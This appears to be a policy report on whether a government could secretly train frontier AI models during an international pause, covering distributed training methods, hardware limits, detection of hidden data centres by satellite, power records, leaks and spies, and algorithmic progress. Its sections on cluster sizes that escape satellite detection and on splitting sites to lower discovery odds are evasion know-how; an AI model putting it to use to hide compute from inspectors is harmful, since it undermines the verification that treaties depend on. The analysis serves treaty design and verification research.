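According to Epoch AI, sites using DiLoCo can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Sites can also send only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits each, and save what they left out for a later message. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet in 2026 with 30 steps between messages and each message compressed 146-fold, which together cut the data sent by a factor of about 4,400. The same saving would cut DeepSeek-V3's communication time from 5,000 years to a little over one year. In newer versions of DiLoCo, sites also keep computing while they send.

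Averaging makes training less efficient because sites that train alone settle on slightly different solutions. Rahman compares two copies to walkers going down parallel valleys with a hill between them. Each walker is getting lower, but the average of their positions may be on the hill. From published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the experiments behind it used small models.

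Sites with thousands of chips each would lose much less, because there would be fewer of them. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Some of the work in training a modern model hardly needs fast links. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows the main stage of training, copies of the model attempt many problems and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The copies can work separately and be a few updates out of date. Epoch AI describes a run by the company Prime Intellect in which more than 800 machines in different places generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the compute in a very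 large future run would go to such work. Scattered chips are therefore less of a handicap for a developer who already has a good base model than for one who must train one from scratch.

### Memory

A chip can calculate quickly only with numbers stored in its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to the processor. In training, each weight typically takes up 16 bytes, because the chips must store the weight, its proposed change and a running record of earlier changes. Wojdyla calculates that Marin's 535 billion weights therefore need about 8.6 trillion bytes. An Nvidia B200 chip holds about 200 billion bytes, so one copy of the model fills at least 44 chips, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

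With DiLoCo, every site must hold a full copy of the model, so memory sets a minimum size for each site. Sixteen H100s, with 80 billion bytes of memory each, have room for about 80 billion weights. When Epoch AI wrote about AI's power problem, the largest model whose training details it knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion weights. One copy of Behemoth would need at least 400 H100s.

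Some of the known smuggling deals meet this threshold and others don't. The electrical appliance maker that bought about 2,400 H100s could hold several copies of a model that size. The companies that ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time could fit at most 1 to 1.5 trillion weights, and less in practice. They could train a smaller model or split one model between sites, but the sites would again have to exchange data at every step.

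### Mixed chips

A smuggled stock would also mix faster and slower chips. In ordinary training, all the chips wait for the slowest at every step. With separate sites, each site can use one type of chip, so differences in speed matter only when the sites average their results.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google trained a small model on eight groups of chips, four on each of two types of Google chip. The slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation. When every group waited for the others, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When none waited, the chips worked all the time, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 38 to 26. A short wait for slower groups brought the score back to 37 and kept the chips fully busy.

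The model in this experiment had only 2 billion weights, and all the chips came from one manufacturer. Still, the result suggests that mixing chips is a minor engineering problem that wouldn't prevent training. The same team also let extra groups of chips join and leave during a run without harming the model, which would suit a project that acquired its chips gradually.

### Power and cooling

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power needs of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 50,000 need about 50 megawatts and 500,000 need about 500. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. Ten-megawatt data centres are ordinary, but 500 megawatts is about half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few places have that much to spare.

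Splitting a training run across sites also splits its power demand. According to Rahman's summary, Epoch AI's power study concludes that a run drawing 10,000 megawatts across 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, is technically feasible. Power therefore limits each site more than the whole project, and inspectors can also use power demand as a clue.

### Breakdowns without spare parts

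The best public figure on hardware failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B. Rahman cites 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. That works out to one failure per chip every 5.8 years.

Over two years, a project would have about 35 failures for every 100 chips. If every failure destroyed a chip and the project had no replacements, it would lose 29 percent of its chips (1 − e^−0.35). The losses would build up gradually, so they would reduce its total compute by only about 15 percent. The actual losses would probably be much smaller, since technicians can fix many failures by restarting a machine or replacing a cable. If one failure in ten destroyed a chip, the project would lose about 3 percent of its chips. The failure rate could rise as the chips age, though, and 54 days of data are too few to show whether it would.

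Interruptions are a bigger problem than lost chips. In ordinary training, one failure stops the whole cluster until software removes the broken machine and restarts the run. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 500,000 chips would have a failure every six minutes.

Douillard and colleagues simulated training with one failure per chip per year, about six times Meta's rate, and assumed that recovery takes tens of seconds. With 150,000 chips, an ordinary run did useful work 72 percent of the time. That rose to 88 percent for a run that could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and to 98 percent for one split into eight independent groups. With 1.2 million chips, the eight-group run still did useful work 88 percent of the time. At the simulated rate, 150,000 chips would have more failures in total than 500,000 chips at Meta's rate, so breakdowns alone would not stop a large hidden project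 with equally good recovery software.

Nvidia sells a platform that automatically detects failed hardware and restarts training, and offers separate software that resumes a run on the remaining healthy chips. A secret project could use copies it already had, but its engineers would have to maintain them without the company's help. They also could not return faulty servers, so they would have to repair them with parts from other broken machines.

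### Rahman's simulation

Rahman's study, published in May 2026, estimates how far a developer could get using only very small clusters. Each simulated cluster has at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The clusters communicate over home internet connections of 100 megabits per second.

Epoch AI argues that a very long training run is pointless, because a shorter one that starts later, with better chips, better methods and more money, will overtake it. At today's pace of improvement, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow yearly improvement to 6 percent for chips, 50 percent for methods and 3 percent for spending, which extends the limit to 740 days, or about two years.

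The simulator then multiplies the clusters' combined output by an efficiency made up of four factors:

efficiency = interval × compression × divergence × splitting

The interval factor covers the loss, usually 2 to 10 percent, from copies of the model training alone for many steps. The compression factor is 0.99, because compressing messages causes a 1 percent loss. The divergence factor covers the loss from averaging copies that have become different. This is the largest loss in most runs, with a factor between 0.90 and 0.15. The splitting factor applies only when several clusters share one copy of the model and have to send each other compressed intermediate results.

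This efficiency doesn't account for another loss from using small clusters. They have too little memory for the model size that would make the best use of the training compute, so the developer trains a smaller model on far more data than it can use well. Rahman therefore also estimates the compute that a single, well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target training compute (FLOP) | Clusters | Efficiency | Compute the model is worth (FLOP) | Upfront hardware cost |
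|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 | 7 | 0.60 | 3.3×10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1×10^25 | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5, 6.6×10^25 | 2,880 | 0.42 | 1.9×10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

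Efficiency recovers in the last two rows partly because each pair of clusters shares one copy of the model, which leaves fewer copies to average. But the clusters in each pair communicate slowly, so these runs need many more chips.

Scattering chips adds almost nothing to the cost of the smallest runs. Two small clusters can pass 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, for $1.6 million and produce a model about as good as one from a normal cluster. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 34 clusters can pass that for $31 million. A run at that scale costs about three times as much as in a single cluster, according to Rahman.

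The penalty for scattering the chips is much larger at 10^26 FLOP. Under Rahman's assumptions, about 2,000 H100s in one place, costing about $100 million, could do that run in 740 days using 8-bit numbers. The scattered version costs nearly forty times as much and produces a worse model. The scattered run with GPT-5's raw compute has an effective compute of only 29 percent of that amount, slightly less than GPT-4's training run. Going from there to 10^26 FLOP adds $1.5 billion to the cost and about 10 percent to the effective compute.

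Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier, but his figures support the narrower claim that it can pass every legal threshold. The most expensive run in the simulation uses a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, or about one-fiftieth after adjusting for the model's quality. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderate overtraining, since developers often overtrain on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But the overtraining in the 10^26 run is not moderate, because its model gets 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size.

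Most of this ceiling comes from the limit of 16 H100s per cluster, and Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly if the clusters can be larger. Cost also depends on connection speed. The 10^25 run costs $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, $31 million at 100 and $13 million at 1,000.

Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the cheater. The simulated developer has tens of trillions of words of good training text without repeating any, more than anyone has so far gathered from the open web. Every cluster finishes its work on time, and the project runs undetected for two years, though Rahman finds that a six-month run would still exceed the legal thresholds by a wide margin. His assumptions about how the methods scale, by contrast, are mostly pessimistic and leave out future improvements.

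The largest uncertainty is whether results from small experiments hold at the scale of the predictions. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. The simulation applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. For runs where several clusters share a model, using cautious values for just one factor nearly halves the estimated value of the result at 2,000 clusters. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less confident in the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

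### The largest real runs

The largest published run using this kind of training is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained by volunteers who earned rewards through a blockchain. Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round.

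The sites training Covenant-72B worked alone for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were computing about 94.5 percent of the time despite their slow connections. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, spent over eight minutes on each exchange for a model one-seventh the size.

Covenant-72B was also close in quality to two models trained on conventional clusters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, an open model with 65 billion weights. It scored a few points lower than either on some common-sense tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026.

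Rahman puts the training compute of Covenant-72B at 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Marin's run, on about 800 chips in one place, was planned to use more than five times as much. Rahman's largest simulated run uses about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, spread over more than 4,700 clusters instead of 20. GPT-6 Astra's training run is about 2,000 times the size of Covenant-72B's. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised run at 0.1 percent of frontier scale, which is right if the frontier is Grok 4, but the share is about 0.05 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

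Rahman checked the simulator against Covenant-72B. The simulator had assumed that sites could compress their messages only 16-fold, but the real run achieved 146-fold compression with little loss. Rahman changed the assumption, which makes the connection estimates more believable. The run is much weaker evidence about how badly hundreds or thousands of copies of the model would diverge, because it never averaged more than 20.

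No larger finished run seems to have appeared since. The closest in model size is Orion-100B, which the company Macrocosmos split among single A100 chips in five American data centres. Sixteen chips held one copy of the model's 100 billion weights, and three such groups trained in parallel. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the chips ran about 65 percent as fast as they would have in one data centre. Orion-100B therefore offers a possible way around the memory limit, since no site had to hold the whole model.

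But Macrocosmos stopped the Orion-100B run after two days to save money. By then, the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. That works out to about 7×10^20 FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. The run is good evidence about speed, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality a full run would reach.

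Covenant AI has left the network on which it trained its model. Its successors, who renamed the project Teutonic, planned to train a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). They have released much smaller models. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* has 10 billion weights. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a model whose training had not started, so its 110 billion weights were still random numbers. Google's experiments stopped at 9 billion weights, although at that size training across eight separate groups matched ordinary training.

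Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the training compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods would work at frontier scale but doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips this decade. That shortage is an obstacle for companies recruiting volunteers, but a government with a hidden stock would already have the chips. For a hidden project, it matters more whether the methods work at frontier scale.

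### What limits a project with 10,000, 50,000 or 500,000 chips

The table below applies Epoch AI's rule, a factor of 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites, to 80,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in a year. It compares keeping all the chips at one site with splitting them into sites of 5,000, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, or sites of 250, a typical order from a Chinese smuggler.

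| H100s | Power | Failures per day | One site | Sites of 5,000 | Sites of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 5 | 8 years | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50,000 | 50 MW | 24 | 19 months | 30 months | 4.5 years |
| 500,000 | 500 MW | 240 | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |

These times are rough, and those for many sites are probably too short. In Rahman's simulator, 34 clusters keep 37 percent of their compute, while Epoch AI's rule gives about 50 percent. But Rahman expects larger models to diverge less, which would help a frontier run. If the chips reached only Marin's 21.5 percent of rated speed, every time in the table would nearly double.

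A project with 10,000 chips would be limited by its number of chips. An experienced operator could handle the power demand and the breakdowns, since Meta ran 16,384 H100s with more failures per day than this project would have. Even with all the chips in one building, the project could not repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run within a two-year pause. It could repeat GPT-5's in six months, or in about 13 months if the chips stayed in 40 separate places.

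Scattering matters most to a project with 50,000 chips. In one 50-megawatt building, the chips could finish the GPT-6 Astra run in 19 months, within a two-year pause. Spread over ten sites, they would finish about six months after the pause ended. In groups of 250, they would take more than four years, and each site could hold only about 1.25 trillion weights. To finish during the pause, the project would have to bring its chips together, and even then it would finish late if its engineers did no better than Marin's.

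A project with 500,000 chips could finish training in months even if it wasted more than half of them. It would need several sites, because very few places could supply 500 megawatts to one. If it used 100 sites of 5,000 chips, memory would not be a problem. The project would be limited by its supply of technicians and spare parts, since it would have 240 failures a day, and by its training method, which would have to work across five times as many sites as Covenant-72B averaged, on a model many times larger. One organisation would also have to control all the chips, which would not be the case at first if they were smuggled.

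## How long a hidden cluster could run before it was found

A hidden project has to keep its chips running until training ends, and their heat, their power use and the staff who maintain them can all lead inspectors to the site. A larger site finishes sooner but is easier to find. Nobody has measured how likely inspectors would be to find a secret AI cluster in a given year, so estimates of how long one would stay hidden depend on indirect evidence.

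### Cooling and power

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100s, fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing its heat takes large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore unusual.

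This sign disappears as sites get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioners.

| H100s at one site | Power | Can satellites pick it out if nobody hides it? | Time to repeat GPT-5 | Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 weeks | 10 months |
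| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 6 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 5 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 53 years | 800 years |

A site too small for satellites to detect is also too small to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run by itself during a pause. But 5,000 H100s, half the number at which satellites can reliably detect a site, could repeat GPT-5's final run in about 13 months. The training times assume today's methods and chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

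The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range the software starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

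Searching a whole country is also harder than sorting a sample of images. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres, warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some are too obscure for anyone to have mentioned them, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute. Those sites are in the United States, and most of their owners are presumably not trying to hide them.

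Inspectors could also search electricity records, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many, but they would also have to check smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, which have similarly steady loads. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, about what 80,000 H100s would draw.

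The list of sites to check becomes unmanageable below 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Searching electricity records also depends on utilities handing them over, and the records don't cover sites that generate their own power. Using satellites and electricity records together narrows the search more than using either alone, because they miss different sites.

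Newer chips will weaken both methods. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site with chips two years newer than the H100 would hold about 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

### Sites that somebody is hiding

All of this assumes that the owner does not try to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners did try, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 in one place would be difficult, and they stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

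Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about finding small sites. They think a national government that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. It would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would not stand out in electricity records. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for buildings, because separate sites can train one model together.

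Sensors that detect vibration and noise could help confirm a suspected underground site. But they have to be close to it, so they are of little use until inspectors have other evidence of where to look.

### Data centres under the sea

A government might also try putting its chips on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a government could do a training run there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They estimate that this would need 150 to 200 megawatts, counting networking and other equipment more fully than Koopmanschap and Barten do. Undersea cables already carry several times as much power, and the surrounding water makes cooling easy.

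Existing underwater data centres are much smaller than a 100,000-chip cluster would be. Microsoft ran 864 servers, without the graphics chips used for AI, off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander has placed modules of about 400 servers each off Hainan. A 100,000-chip cluster would need 75 to 100 2-megawatt capsules, and nobody has verifiably run one that powerful under water.

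Maintenance is the biggest obstacle. Technicians in a large training cluster regularly unplug and reseat connectors, clean optical fibres and replace failed links. Crews would have to raise a sealed capsule to do any of this. A government could install many spare chips and connections instead, but Teague and colleagues expect the run would still fall badly behind schedule. They think only a wealthy state that valued secrecy far above cost could manage it.

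Once the capsules were running, they would be hard to find. At a depth of 35 metres in most coastal waters, their heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. In calm, sheltered water the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which satellites would be more likely to detect. The capsules' transformers would hum, but a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, usually inside the country's territorial sea. Ships and wind farms make the same tone, so investigators would probably need an underwater drone with sonar to confirm the source. The host country might well notice the drone, so Teague and colleagues recommend that an agreement explicitly allow such surveys.

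Building the site would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Monitors can follow these ships by satellite and watch the few shipyards that can build large pressure-resistant hulls. Repairs would then bring ships back repeatedly. Monitors could still miss a cable that a government laid before they started watching.

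Teague and colleagues judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can walk into both, and construction there attracts less attention. Underwater sites therefore add little to the risk that a hidden cluster goes unnoticed, although the study gives inspectors a reason to watch cable ships.

### Staff, suppliers and spies

People can reveal a site that no satellite would pick out. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the reports on three AI models:

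| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out most people who build and maintain the data centres or work for suppliers.

The chance that a secret project is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The secret would survive the year 99 percent of the time with ten people, 75 percent with 287 (0.999^287), and 28 percent with 1,254. The rate is invented, and a careful government could also keep most workers from learning what the site was for. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post on whether companies could automate AI research in secret, also mentions how important the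 secret is, since people have more reason to speak out about something momentous.

A small team can run a project that copies a known training recipe. The Marin project, for example, has about ten employees. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the project. But people would still have to run the building and replace broken parts.

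The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to keep a large, urgent project secret. Spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite wartime security. The project needed so many scientists so quickly that it couldn't be choosy about whom it hired, whereas a project that stays small and takes its time can be much more selective.

Inspectors could make leaks more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has declared, and giving them regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report and financial rewards. These measures would work best at declared sites, because inspectors can't interview the staff of a site they don't know exists. But some proposals call for monitoring where AI researchers work, which might show that a group of them was unaccounted for.

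Suppliers are another source of information, because a data centre needs a lot of specialised equipment besides AI chips. A government that builds its own equipment can avoid outside suppliers, but more of its own people then have to know about the work.

Spying needs no permission from the host government. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. AI may be making spying harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, describes AI as a boon to the surveillance that governments use to catch foreign spies, though it also describes limits to what AI can do.

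### The odds of lasting one or two years

If the chance of discovery stays the same throughout, the odds of a project going unnoticed are:

chance of lasting t years = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^t

The table uses three illustrative rates. None of them is an estimate from evidence.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Lasts 2 months | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
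| 20% | 96% | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| 40% | 92% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 60% | 86% | 63% | 40% | 16% |

If a hidden project had a 20 percent chance of being found each year, it would more likely than not last through a two-year pause. At 60 percent a year, the chance that it had been found would pass 50 percent after about nine months.

The formula also shows when a large, fast project is safer for a cheater than a small, slow one. Repeating GPT-6 Astra's run takes 40,000 H100s for two years or 160,000 for six months. If the smaller cluster has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year, it has a 64 percent chance of finishing undetected. The larger cluster has the same chance of finishing even if its yearly chance of discovery is 59 percent, because it runs for only a quarter as long. In general, doubling the number of chips halves the length of the run, so it helps the cheater unless it more than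 doubles the chance of discovery in any given week.

A site becomes much easier to spot as it grows from 1,000 to 10,000 H100s, so a slightly smaller one can be much less likely to be found. Above 10,000, satellites can pick out an undisguised site, and growing from 50,000 to 100,000 may add little risk of detection by satellite. However, the larger site would need more chips, staff, suppliers and electricity.

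Splitting the project into small sites would lengthen the training and give inspectors more sites to find. Sixteen sites of 5,000 H100s would take about 21 months to repeat GPT-6 Astra's run, using Epoch AI's rule for the loss from training at separate sites. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding each site in a year, the chance that they found none would be about 24 percent. A single site of 80,000 would finish in one year, so even with a 60 percent yearly chance of being found, it would have a 40 percent chance of staying hidden. If the yearly chance for each small site were only 1 percent, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would rise to 76 percent. Small sites are therefore safer only if they are extremely hard to find. Losing one would not have to stop the training, but inspectors would then know that the project existed.

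A constant detection rate is a simplification. The risk of being found is probably highest while the owner is moving chips and fitting out the building, and lower once the cluster is running. A project that finished this stage before the pause would have a better chance of staying hidden than the table suggests. But inspectors would improve with practice, and records from one search could help with the next.

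### How the published judgements compare

Few people have estimated the chance that a hidden cluster would be discovered, and those who have seldom say over what period. The commenter who wanted to dismantle most of the world's chips put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. If that means 70 percent over a ten-year project, the yearly chance is about 11 percent, and 79 percent of such projects would stay hidden through a two-year pause. If it means 70 percent within two years, the yearly chance is about 45 percent, and only 30 percent would stay hidden.

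One author of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 chips. If "very likely" means 90 percent over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040, the yearly chance is about 19 percent. That is close to the lowest rate in the table, but it is enough for the plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. With a 20 percent chance of being found each year, only 11 percent of projects would last ten years.

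The same detection rate is much less reassuring in a soft pause. Repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run on 500,000 chips would take two months, and the project would have a 96 percent chance of going unnoticed. Even if the AI Futures Project is right that inspectors would eventually find a large hidden cluster, they might not find it in time during a one- or two-year pause.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a 5,000-chip site, which suggests a low yearly detection rate for sites of that size. After seventeen months, investigators had not established where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were, which suggests the rate may be low for larger numbers too. But those chips may be spread over many sites or not hidden at all, and the investigators had no power to search inside China. A yearly rate of 40 percent or more seems plausible for a single site above 50,000 H100s if inspections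 are intrusive and several intelligence agencies are looking for it, but 20 percent looks high for a 5,000-chip site.

### What agencies might know, and whether officials would act

Open research may understate how easily a hidden project could be found. Clymer's test and Epoch AI's map rely on material that anyone can buy or look up, whereas intelligence agencies can use better satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. That is a good reason to treat the 10-megawatt line as a cautious estimate of what can be detected, at least for undisguised sites. But it doesn't give a lower line to use instead, and a government hiding a cluster would know far more about foreign intelligence methods than the public does.

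Officials might also learn of a site and do nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover what happens after inspectors detect a violation. Evidence from spies is especially hard to act on because, as Baker and colleagues point out, other countries find it hard to check. An agency may also refuse to publish it for fear of exposing its source. A government that was certain could act alone, by sabotage or a military strike, but it would be taking a great risk on evidence it might be unable to show anyone else.

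A slow government response helps a hidden project in the same way as a lower chance of discovery. Suppose a training run takes a year, the yearly chance of discovery is 40 percent, and governments need six months to respond. The project then only has to stay hidden for the first six months, which raises its chance of finishing from 60 to 77 percent. If governments took as long to respond as the Megaspeed dispute has already lasted, the project could finish even if inspectors found it on the first day.

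## How fast better algorithms shrink the hardware needed

Most of the chip counts so far assume that training methods stay as they were in late 2026. If methods improve during a pause, a hidden project can use a smaller cluster or finish sooner, and either makes it harder to catch. Estimates of past improvement range from about twofold to a rumoured tenfold a year. Nobody knows what the rate would be in a pause, but there is evidence on whether new methods need large clusters and how easily they spread.

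### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency by comparing two methods at equal performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

A gain of 2 means that half as many chips can do the same job in the same time.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) summarises their yearly rate as about threefold, and Rahman uses the same figure for today's pace, but 22,000-fold over eleven years averages closer to 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Whitfill's criticism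 that the models measured as more efficient also tended to have more training compute. Correcting for this could cut the total about tenfold, which would leave a rate of about twofold a year.

An experiment points to a similar rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a representative public recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly affected each other, so together they cut compute about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. But Patel and Han used only public methods, and their largest runs used a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

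### From a yearly rate to a number of chips

With today's methods, repeating Grok 4's training run over one year takes about 40,000 H100s. A project that starts a year from now would need about 13,000 if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or about 27,000 if it improves 1.5-fold.

Rahman assumes the 1.5-fold rate for a world under MIRI's draft treaty. The draft is meant to stop algorithmic research completely, but Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. He chose the rate after corresponding with the people who wrote the draft, so it is an informed guess. At that rate, an improvement that now takes one year would take 2.7 years.

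| Yearly gain | One-year run starting in 1 year | One-year run starting in 2 years | Fewest chips that can finish within a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 1.5-fold | 27,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| 2-fold | 20,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 3-fold | 13,000 | 4,400 | 13,000 |
| 10-fold | 4,000 | 400 | 2,500 |

The last column falls slowly because a developer settles most of the recipe before a run begins, so waiting for better methods uses up training time. With a threefold yearly gain, the best plan for a two-year pause is to wait 13 months and then train for 11, which takes about 13,000 chips. With a 1.5-fold gain, waiting doesn't help, and the best plan is to start on the first day. At the rates researchers have measured, better algorithms reduce the stock needed during a soft pause by a third at most. They matter much more if the pause lasts many years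 or the yearly gain is close to tenfold.

Faster algorithmic progress would also make frontier training possible for countries with few chips. GPT-6 Astra's training run takes twice as many chips as Grok 4's, so repeating it within two years would require at least about 27,000 chips with a threefold gain and 5,000 with a tenfold gain. Russia, which reportedly received nearly 9,000 smuggled chips, would have far too few with a threefold gain but more than enough with a tenfold gain.

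### What OpenAI's loss record shows

The threefold estimate covers models up to 2023. The best newer evidence is in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage that produces a base model. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants developers to use pretraining loss for shared safety limits.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. To calculate it, a tester looks up the probability the model assigned to each token in the test text given the tokens before it, takes the negative logarithm of each probability and averages the results. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model is given "I really like" and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

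GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

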